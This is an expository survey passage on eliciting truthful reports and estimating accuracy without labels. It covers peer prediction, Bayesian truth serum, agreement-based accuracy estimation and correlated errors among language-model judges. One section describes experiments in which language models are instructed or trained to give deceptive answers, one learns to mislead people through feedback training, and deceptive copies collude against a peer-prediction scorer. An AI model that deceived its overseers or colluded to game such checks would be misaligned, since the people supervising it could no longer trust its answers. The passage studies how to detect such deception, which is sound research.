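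P(x) = P(yes) × P(x | yes) + P(no) × P(x | no)

The rule to be learned, P(yes | x) = P(yes) × P(x | yes) / P(x), uses the same quantities. Unlabeled drawings can therefore give information about the rule, for example when the drawings of each digit form a clump.

To test this, Schölkopf and colleagues reexamined published comparisons of supervised and semi-supervised methods. They sorted the data sets by whether the inputs caused the label, were effects of it, or shared a common cause with it. Unlabeled data generally didn't help where the inputs were causes, but it helped on several of the other data sets. This fits their prediction, but the evidence is limited because they had to judge the causal direction of each data set themselves, and the inputs were clearly causes in only a few.

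Unlabeled data can bring a small benefit even when P(x) gives no information about P(y | x), because the halfway rule for thresholds reduces the number of labels needed for every labeling. Unlabeled data may also fail to help when the label causes the inputs. In Ben-David and colleagues' examples with two bell curves, each label generates its own clump, yet a program that looks for a sparse region still chooses the wrong boundary.

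Inputs can also have several causes. For example, the words on a web page depend on both its subject and its language. Knowing that the label is one of the causes isn't enough to identify which clumps correspond to the label.

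## Paying people for truth that cannot be verified: peer prediction, 2004 to 2026

Dawid and Skene could treat their anaesthetists' ratings as honest opinions because the doctors had no reason to hide what they thought. People who earn money or status from their answers may have a reason to be dishonest. A restaurant reviewer might praise a friend's cooking, keep quiet about a bad meal for fear of retaliation, or write the review without eating there. A website can pay for accuracy if the right answer will come out later, as it does for a weather forecast. It can't do so when quality is a matter of opinion or when only a product's owner knows how often it breaks down.

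In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a way to reward people for honest reports that cannot be verified. Their method, peer prediction, scores each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's.

### Why paying for agreement fails

In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all restaurants are good and half are poor. A meal is pleasant 85% of the time at a good restaurant and 45% of the time at a poor one, so 65% of all meals are pleasant.

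A diner who has an unpleasant meal should conclude that the restaurant is probably poor, but the chance that the next diner has a pleasant meal is still 54%. If a review website pays her for agreeing with the next diner, she will report "pleasant". A buyer who has a bad experience with an online seller whose record is spotless has the same incentive to misreport.

In peer prediction, the website has the three percentages and does the calculation for her. It works out that the next diner will report "pleasant" with probability 54% if she reports "unpleasant" and 71% if she reports "pleasant". Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the website gave to the next diner's actual report.

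| Her report | Next diner reports "pleasant" | Next diner reports "unpleasant" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pleasant" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "Unpleasant" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

After an unpleasant meal, her expected score is −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she lies. After a pleasant meal, it is −0.60 if she reports honestly and −0.66 if she lies. Honesty scores higher because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster maximizes her expected score only by giving the probabilities she believes. The diner doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the website to do the calculation correctly and expects the next diner to be honest.

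The website can add a constant to every score to make the payments positive. It can also multiply the scores to make effort worthwhile, but this can be expensive. Somebody who stays at home and always writes "pleasant" expects a score of −0.656, compared with −0.632 for somebody who eats there and reports honestly. To make up for one dollar's worth of effort, the website must pay about $42 per point, which puts the best and worst scores in the table $38 apart. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several others and averaging the results to reduce this variation.

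The method also works only if one person's experience changes the odds of another's, a condition called stochastic relevance. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, describes a proposed scheme for eliciting honest grades that broke this condition. The scheme compared each grader's report with a quantity constructed to be independent of what that grader had seen, so it could not reward honesty, and an internal reviewer rejected it.

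The problem is harder when a rater knows something extra about the next rater. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who can guess what the panel's computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the panel asks only for her own opinion, she may do better by distorting it so that the probabilities calculated from it match her guess. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for separate ratings from each discipline's perspective.

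### Asking people to predict the others

Peer prediction requires the website to know how common each kind of experience is. Miller and colleagues proposed estimating this from past ratings, which a new kind of question doesn't have. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, removes the requirement. People must still share the same background beliefs, but the person running the survey need not know them. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score has two parts:

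information score = ln(actual share giving your answer / geometric mean of everyone's predicted share for it)

prediction score = Σₖ (actual share giving answer k) × ln(your predicted share for k / actual share giving k)

The information score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

The standard illustration is the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because that is the state's best-known city. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say "yes" if it weren't. People know these two figures but start out thinking the two cases are equally likely. Somebody whose hunch is "yes" then puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital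 at 60%, and predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say "yes". Somebody whose hunch is "no" puts the chance at 20% and predicts 66%.

| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predicted shares | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 73% | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| No | 40% | 26% | +0.42 | −0.01 | +0.42 |

The people who said "no" score higher, but people who leaned toward "yes" couldn't have known that. Given what they believed, an honest "yes" had an expected information score of +0.02 and a dishonest "no" had one of −0.33. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium when the group is very large, and other researchers later designed versions for small groups.

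In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same comparison to find the right answer, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Their rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Here the majority wrongly says "yes", but that majority is only 60%, while the average prediction was 73%, so the rule chooses "no", the "surprisingly popular" answer.

The rule works in the example because every prediction is a weighted average of 90% and 60%. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual share of "yes" is 60%, below every prediction. If it is, the actual share is 90%, above every prediction. The assumption that an answer is more common when it is true than when it is false breaks the symmetry. Hui and Walter needed a similar assumption, that a positive test is more common among sick people than healthy ones.

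The rule can fail if people misjudge how others answer. If 10% of people believe a false rumor and everyone else expects only 2% to believe it, the rumor is surprisingly popular. An MIT laboratory web page, *Bayesian truth serum*, lists projects that apply the approach to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. On such questions, how well respondents predict each other matters as much as whether some of them know the answer.

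### Everyone says "pleasant"

Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. But there are other equilibria, including one in which every diner always reports "pleasant". Each diner then scores −0.34, because a "pleasant" report implies a 71% probability that the next report is also "pleasant". A diner who reports "unpleasant" instead scores −0.62. So nobody has a reason to change, and everybody earns more than the −0.63 that honest diners average. Co-training had to avoid the same constant labeling, but here people have a financial reason to choose it.

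To deter collusion, Miller and colleagues proposed having the raters pay each other's scores, so that the group as a whole cannot gain. But always reporting "pleasant" is still an equilibrium, and it saves raters the effort of judging the food. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives such equilibria as one of two main reasons why people seldom use peer prediction in practice. The other is that the mechanism must be given the prior.

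Everyone could also swap the two words. In this example the swap isn't an equilibrium, because the website knows that 65% of meals are pleasant and scores the words accordingly. If pleasant and unpleasant meals were equally common, swapping would be an equilibrium with the same scores as honesty. Knowing the proportions can therefore rule out the swap only when they are unequal.

Researchers ran a 2014 experiment on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to test whether people find the better-paid equilibria. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, reports that participants saw their potential earnings and quickly began coordinating on untruthful reports that paid more. People who were asked for the truth without being rewarded for it answered more truthfully. The review notes that telling the truth took no effort in this experiment. The result therefore shows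 that the incentives can make honest people less truthful, but not how they would affect people who need a reason to do the work.

### What agreement can elicit

One advantage of paying for agreement over peer prediction is that it requires no knowledge of what people believe. The ESP Game, an online game, showed two players the same picture and gave them points when they typed the same word. It collected labels for over 100 million images. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) studies what players reveal in such games. A player who recognizes a woodcock may type "bird" because the other player might not know the species.

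Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved that paying for agreement has an equilibrium in which players report common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on. They also proved that no method without verification can guarantee anything more specific unless it makes assumptions about who knows what. For example, if one player is an expert and the others know nothing, the others' answers don't depend on the facts, so the expert's best response to them doesn't either.

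Their counterexample shows that players may not even reach common knowledge. Here it is as a safety inspection, with payment for giving the same verdict:

| Condition | Probability | Truth | First inspector sees | Second inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | safe | A | A or B |
| B | 35% | faulty | B or C | A or B |
| C | 25% | faulty | B or C | C |

The first inspector always knows whether the machine is safe. The second, on seeing "A or B", thinks "safe" is slightly more likely (53%) and reports that. When the first inspector sees "B or C", she knows the machine is faulty, but she also says "safe", because there is a 58% chance that the condition is B and her colleague will say "safe". Since she now always says "safe", her colleague should too, even on seeing C. Both therefore always report that the machine is safe, although it is faulty 60% of the time and in condition C both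 know it is faulty.

Waggoner and Chen showed that this kind of reasoning does lead to the common-knowledge answer if participants are instead asked for a numerical average and penalized by the squared distance between their answers. They also proved that, under very weak conditions, any method without verification has equilibria in which reports carry no information. The designer can at best make these equilibria pay less than honest reporting.

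### Using many questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh achieved this in 2013 for yes/no questions by having each person answer several questions. Their method pays two raters for agreeing about the same item and charges them for agreeing about different items. Suppose two diners review the same restaurant, and each also reviews one that the other does not. Each diner earns 1 if their reports on the shared restaurant match, and loses 1 if their reports on the two separate restaurants match.

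| Strategy of both diners | Match on the same restaurant | Match on different restaurants | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 62.5% | 54.5% | 0.08 |
| Always "pleasant" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Swap the two words | 62.5% | 54.5% | 0.08 |

Always saying "pleasant" now earns nothing, and the website needs no prior. In 2016, Shnayder and others extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. Their method pays for any pair of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance, so the website must know which pairs do. They proved that no joint strategy pays more than honesty and that ignoring one's own observations always pays less.

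*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) interprets such mechanisms as paying for the mutual information between two people's reports, that is, for how much one report reveals about the other. In its example, two hospitals label medical images, and each earns more when its labels reveal more about the other's. A hospital that distorts its labels can only lose information, but renaming them consistently loses none, so swapping the words pays exactly as much as honesty. Choosing between the two still requires an extra assumption, such as that most people use words in their ordinary sense.

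### Cheap signals that everybody shares

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that the repair fails if people can coordinate on something easier to observe than quality. Suppose half of all restaurants have tablecloths, and diners report "pleasant" whenever they see one. Their reports always match on the same restaurant and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5 each on average. That is about six times what honest diners earn, and they don't have to eat at the restaurant to earn it.

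This is the same failure as in the example of the English and Spanish web pages, where the classifiers agreed perfectly about language. The tablecloth reports contain more mutual information than the honest ones, so a method that pays for mutual information pays more for them, however many restaurants it asks about.

Gao and colleagues' remedy was to obtain some correct answers to use as labels. In peer grading, for example, a teaching assistant can regrade a few assignments. They compared adding these checks to peer prediction with a simpler scheme, which pays students for agreeing with the assistant on the regraded assignments and pays a flat amount for the rest. They found that the simpler scheme gives stronger guarantees with fewer checks than a large family of peer-prediction methods.

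### Peer prediction for language models

Burns and colleagues' concern about errors that human raters cannot detect also applies to the usual automatic substitute for those raters, a second model acting as judge, if the first model is more capable. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction instead. Several models, the participants, answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how well one answer predicts another. For a source s and a target t, the source's score is:

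log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The total score sums this log ratio over all targets and experts. If the expert gives the target's exact answer a probability of 20% on its own and 50% after reading the source's answer, the source scores ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If the source's answer lowers the probability to 10%, it scores −0.69. The expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, which give it some idea of how each responds. The expert doesn't need to know the correct answer, and the method requires no labels. Wen and colleagues' label-search method also relies on mutual predictability, but uses it to choose labels rather than to score respondents.

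Qiu and colleagues' first theorem is that if all participants and experts share the same prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium that pays each of them at least as much as any other equilibrium. The proof uses the same fact about mutual information as the methods for many questions, so consistently renaming the answers can pay just as much. "Honest" means that a model reports the answer it has arrived at, so if all the models share a misconception, the payments encourage them to report it.

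Models trained on different data don't share a prior, and Qiu and colleagues call this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. Their second theorem replaces it with the assumption that everyone's prior is drawn independently from the same population of priors. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, to within ε and with probability 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least:

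(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be associated with another's, L₀ limits how much priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. For a multiple-choice question with four options, I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, one of the answer spaces the paper mentions, it is about 1.6 million of each. The proof also refers to a term with ε² in place of ε, which would raise these numbers. The bound is sufficient but perhaps not necessary. In the settings the paper describes, the experiments used two to six participants, often with one expert, so the theorem offers little support for their results.

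In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To undo the damage, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one instructed to deceive, answer questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subject areas. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. A judge's scores worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four participants were honest, so the honest answers could support each other.

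They also tested how well the scores distinguish honest from deceptive answers, using participants of 2 to 27 billion parameters and experts of 0.135 to 7 billion. A judge model did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap between participants and experts grew, including when participants were more than 100 times larger. They argue that a strong expert can work out the answer itself and gains little from the source, while a weak expert relies on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

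The advantage depends on choosing a weak expert. The table shows how strongly the scores correlate with whether an answer was correct, for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model as judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

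Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a yes/no outcome are always low, so their signs and the comparison matter more than their sizes. With the largest expert, peer prediction gave higher scores to wrong answers. They recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best, which is sensible but means using a few labels to choose a version of a label-free method.

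The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because models' priors differ less in science. The method is least reliable in some areas where answers are also hard to check.

Their theorems cover the case where one participant deviates while the others stay honest, and they say that collusion needs further research. In a preliminary test, they varied how many of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B were instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive copies, and the results were mixed with three. Even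 then, a deceptive copy would on the whole have raised its own score by answering honestly.

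## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone, 2010 to 2026

Peer prediction rewards answers that help predict other people's answers. Researchers have also used agreement to estimate how accurate each respondent is. This helps an engineer who applies classifiers to a new collection of documents but has no labels to test them with.

We can sometimes estimate a single classifier's accuracy without labeled data if we know how common each label is. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, trace this approach to a 2010 paper by Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian. Suppose 22% of web pages are course pages, and a classifier errs equally often on course pages and other pages. If it labels 30% of pages "course", its error rate e must satisfy 0.30 = 0.22(1 − e) + 0.78e, so e is about 14%. But if half the pages were course pages, the classifier would label half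 of all pages "course" whatever its error rate, so we couldn't estimate e this way.

### From agreement rates to error rates

Platanios and colleagues dropped the assumption that we know how common the labels are, and used several classifiers instead. Two yes/no classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is:

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of examples on which both are wrong. If their errors are independent, e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the equation becomes:

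2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three classifiers supply three equations of this kind for three unknown error rates. The solution for the first classifier is:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

The square root can be positive or negative, which gives the same kind of mirror solution as in Hui and Walter's tuberculosis tests. Platanios and colleagues excluded it by assuming that every classifier is more accurate than chance.

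They tested this on NELL, a program that sorts noun phrases from the web into categories such as "river" and "bird". For each category it has several classifiers that use different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs that appear with it. The test covered 15 categories with about 19,000 to 22,000 labeled phrases each, and the labels were used only to check the estimates. When they used three classifiers and assumed that their errors were independent, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible. NELL's designers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent, but the rate at which two classifiers erred together differed from the rate predicted by independence by an average of about eight times the predicted rate.

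Without independence, the equations no longer have a single solution. N classifiers have 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, counting the joint error rate of every subset, but only 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement rates. Four classifiers give 15 unknowns and 11 equations. Platanios and colleagues chose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow. For NELL, this reduced the average gap between estimated and true error rates to 0.5 points and ranked the four classifiers correctly in every category. NELL's error rates were often below 10%, which limits how large the gap can be. On a harder task, guessing from brain scans which of two story passages a person was reading, the gap was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

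### The same idea with covariances

Parisi and colleagues worked with covariances instead. If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, the covariance of two classifiers measures how strongly their answers rise and fall together. Let p be a classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true "yes" cases and its accuracy on true "no" cases. Let b be the class imbalance, the share of true "yes" cases minus the share of true "no" cases. If the errors are independent given the true label, the covariance of classifiers i and j is:

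qᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

To see why, suppose a classifier gets a share ψ of the "yes" cases right and a share η of the "no" cases. Its average answer is 2ψ − 1 on "yes" cases and 1 − 2η on "no" cases. The gap between them is 2(ψ + η − 1), which equals 2(2p − 1). Under conditional independence, two classifiers' answers are correlated only because the true label shifts both averages. Their covariance is therefore the product of their gaps and P(yes) × P(no). This last factor equals (1 − b²)/4, and its 4 cancels the two 2s in the gaps.

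Suppose half the cases are "yes", so b = 0, and classifiers A, B and C have balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Then 2p − 1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the covariances are:

- A and B: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- A and C: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- B and C: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Someone who knows only the covariances can calculate (2p − 1)² for A as 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2p − 1 is 0.8 or −0.8, and A's accuracy p is 0.9 or 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.8 or 0.2 for B and 0.7 or 0.3 for C. The three accuracies must be either all the higher values or all the lower ones, so assuming that most of the classifiers beat chance is enough to choose between them.

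If b is unknown, the covariances still rank the classifiers but don't give their accuracies. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, found b by also measuring how the answers vary together in groups of three. For three classifiers with independent errors, this quantity is:

−2b(1 − b²)(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)(2p₃ − 1)

Once b is known, each classifier's average answer makes it possible to separate its accuracy on "yes" cases from its accuracy on "no" cases. The mirror solution is still possible, because reversing the sign of b and of every 2p − 1 leaves this quantity and the covariances unchanged. Jaffe and colleagues therefore also assumed that most classifiers beat chance. Label models, which combine hand-written labeling functions, use equations of the same kind.

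### When the best classifier looks worst

Now suppose B and C have the same accuracies as before but tend to make the same mistakes, so both are wrong on 15% of cases instead of the 6% expected under independence. This raises their covariance from 0.24 to 0.60 and leaves the other two covariances unchanged. The estimate of (2p − 1)² for A is now 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.256.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
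|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The best classifier now looks worst, and with only three classifiers the mistake can't be detected from the votes. Platanios and colleagues' more flexible method would give the same wrong numbers, because it favors explanations with independent errors, and one with fully independent errors fits these votes.

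A fourth classifier allows a check. Let D have an accuracy of 0.75 and make independent errors. Under independence, multiplying the covariance of A and B by that of C and D must give the same result as multiplying the covariance of A and D by that of B and C. The products here are 0.096 and 0.24, so some of the classifiers must share errors. But two explanations fit, if all four classifiers err equally often on "yes" and "no" cases:

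| Explanation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C share errors | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| A and D share errors | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Both explanations predict every combination of the four votes with exactly the same frequency, so no amount of unlabeled data can decide between them.

### Cartels

Parisi and colleagues analyzed a group of classifiers that approximate some target other than the truth. They called the group a cartel because they imagined an interest group trying to mislead a decision-maker, but the mathematics is the same if the group shares an honest misconception.

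When all errors are independent, the covariances between different classifiers come from a matrix of rank one. Each classifier has a single number, proportional to 2p − 1, and the covariance of any two classifiers is the product of their numbers. Parisi and colleagues proved that one cartel raises the rank to two and conjectured that k independent cartels raise it to k + 1. A rank of two is therefore evidence of a second target, but the covariances don't identify which target is the truth.

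The combined classifier weights each vote by the strongest pattern in the table. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, the strength of the honest pattern is (1 − b²) times the sum of (2p − 1)² over the honest classifiers. The strength of the cartel's pattern is the same sum over its members, with p measured against the cartel's target. A group's pattern is stronger when the group is larger or its members agree more closely.

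Suppose b = 0, six honest classifiers are right 70% of the time, and three cartel members match their own target, which is unrelated to the true label, 90% of the time. The pattern of agreement among the honest classifiers has a strength of 6 × 0.4² = 0.96, and the cartel's has a strength of 3 × 0.8² = 1.92. Given enough data, the method puts all its weight on the cartel and is right half the time, while a simple majority vote of all nine is right 74% of the time.

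The method does better when the cartel is small or the honest classifiers are good. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers with balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8. With 20 cartel members, their method remained almost perfect while majority voting did much worse, but every method they tried failed when the cartel was large enough. They also ran 33 standard learning algorithms on 17 real data sets. Where errors were roughly independent, the strongest pattern accounted for over 80% of the total. Where many of the algorithms barely beat chance, the strongest pattern accounted for only 51% and the second strongest for 15%, although the researchers had not planted a cartel in those data.

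### Disagreement between copies of one network

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same neural network twice on the same labeled data, changing only random choices such as the order of the examples. The share of new, unlabeled examples on which the two copies disagreed was close to their error rate.

This is surprising because two copies could easily make exactly the same mistakes and never disagree. For yes/no answers, disagreement equals the error rate only if each copy shares half of its errors with the other.

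Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate between two trained copies of a model matches their error rate on average if the copies are calibrated as a group. Suppose 90% of the copies answer "yes" on a certain set of examples. Calibration means that "yes" is correct for 90% of that set. Two randomly chosen copies then disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the examples. A random copy is wrong if it answers "yes" when the truth is "no" (0.9 × 0.1) or "no" when the truth is "yes" (0.1 × 0.9), also 18% in total. If "yes" is correct for only 70% of the set, the error rate rises to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%, but the copies still disagree on 18%.

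Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this calibration condition tends to fail where the method would be most useful. They found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, and disagreement rises on unfamiliar data. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

### Borrowing labels from familiar data

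Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated models' accuracy on new data using labels only from the original data. Earlier work had shown that, for many kinds of change in the data, different models' accuracies on the original and new data lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that in these cases the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks lie close to almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the line can be estimated from agreement rates and then used to predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the original data.

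For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of the old data and 75% of the new, and another pair agrees on 80% and 60%. Agreement on the new data then falls 1.5 points for each point it falls on the old data. By the same line, a network whose labeled test accuracy on the old data is 86% should be right on about 69% of the new data. This example leaves out a rescaling that makes the points fit a line better.

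The labels on the old data fix each network's position on the line, so there is no mirror solution. However, the match between the lines is an observed regularity, and Baek and colleagues found it only for neural networks. It could also fail if every network relied on the same spurious feature and that feature stopped correlating with the label in the new data. The networks could then keep agreeing while their accuracy fell.

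Logic can supply other outside information. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), which shares its main title with the earlier study by Platanios and colleagues, adds logical constraints between categories and reports better estimates than competing methods. For instance, no noun phrase names both a bird and a river, so if one classifier labels a phrase a bird and another labels it a river, at least one is wrong. Such a constraint catches mistakes that agreement within one category would miss, although classifiers that answer "no" to everything also satisfy it.

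### How often language models make the same mistake

Recent measurements suggest that errors by language models from different companies are not close to independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

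Models may agree on some wrong answers because those answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match anyway. They then scored the pair's agreement on wrong answers on a scale where 0 is that baseline and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose free-form writing was most similar, measured by how well their texts compressed together, averaged 0.17, while the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. But this adjustment removes mistakes that nearly all models share, which also cause errors in accuracy estimates.

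*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models err on the same items when they judge which of two responses is better. Its measure, error correlation, is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when judges are always wrong together. The table gives the average error correlation for three groups of judges on two data sets. The last column shows what the agreement formula would give for equally accurate judges with those correlations.

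| Judges | Data set | Actual accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy implied by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 77% |
| Three Gemini models | RewardBench | 87% | 0.42 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 97% |
| Five open-weight models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 80% |
| Three Gemini models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.32 | 81% |
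| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 91% |

For the GPT, Claude and Grok group on PKU-SafeRLHF, the formula would estimate an error rate of 9% when the true rate is 29%. Using judges from different companies didn't lower the correlation, which on RewardBench averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 for pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model, but adding weaker judges didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

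These measurements depend on the reference labels, because all judges that correctly answer a mislabeled item appear to make the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which four models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. In two cases the models were right but had written the answer in a different form. In a third, all four gave a reaction's energy per mole, while the key gave it per gram.

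Shared errors also limit how much a panel of models can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r, the average error correlation, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items, and Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error profiles would have reached about 94%. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was right on 91% of the items where all nine agreed and on 63% of the others. But independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong, and these were wrong on 9% of the items where they all agreed.

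Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's errors from the votes, did not fix this problem. It was right on 70.7% of the same items, slightly below the majority vote. On another data set it was slightly more accurate than the majority vote, at 89.5% compared with 88.7%. The best single judge was more accurate than both methods on three of the four data sets, but finding that judge requires labels.

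### When a bloc should count as one vote

One remedy is to give less weight to models that agree too often. Berti-Equille (2026) tested this in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* with 13 agents built from five base models, where an agent is a model with a particular set of instructions or tools. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the largest group was six agents built on Llama 3.2, which were right 43% to 49% of the time. Four agents built on Qwen 2.5 were right 76% to 83% of the time. Standard estimators ranked the Llama group as the most reliable because its members agreed with one another, and the estimators did worse than a majority vote.

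Berti-Equille's method gives each member of a bloc of k agents a weight of 1/k, so the bloc counts as about one vote. It finds blocs either from the agents' base models or from how often agents give the same answer. It does not look for shared mistakes, because when a bloc has the majority, its answers are treated as correct, so its members appear to make no mistakes. The method raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 MMLU questions and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000.

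The improvement depended on the largest bloc being weak. Across 2,852 smaller groups of agents on four benchmarks, reducing the largest bloc's weight helped when that bloc was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that distinguishes these cases without labels. The example with classifiers A to D shows that such a statistic may not always exist, since two explanations that rank the classifiers differently can produce identical votes.

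On three of the benchmarks, using 20 labeled questions to choose the single best agent was more accurate than every vote-combining method Berti-Equille tested. So few labels can be enough because the agents differ widely in accuracy. An agent that is right 80% of the time answers about 16 of the 20 correctly, and one that is right 45% of the time answers about nine.

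## Networks trained to agree with themselves, 2013 to 2026

Researchers have used agreement to train networks as well as to estimate their accuracy. A network trained this way learns from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. The training teaches it to make confident predictions on the unlabeled images and to keep the same predictions when a program alters those images.

### Confident answers and empty regions

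The demand for confidence came first. In 2005, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed penalizing a classifier for unsure answers on unlabeled examples. They measured unsureness by entropy, which for a yes/no answer with probability p is:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0.69 at 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%. Their method maximizes:

log-probability of the known labels − λ × total entropy on the unlabeled examples

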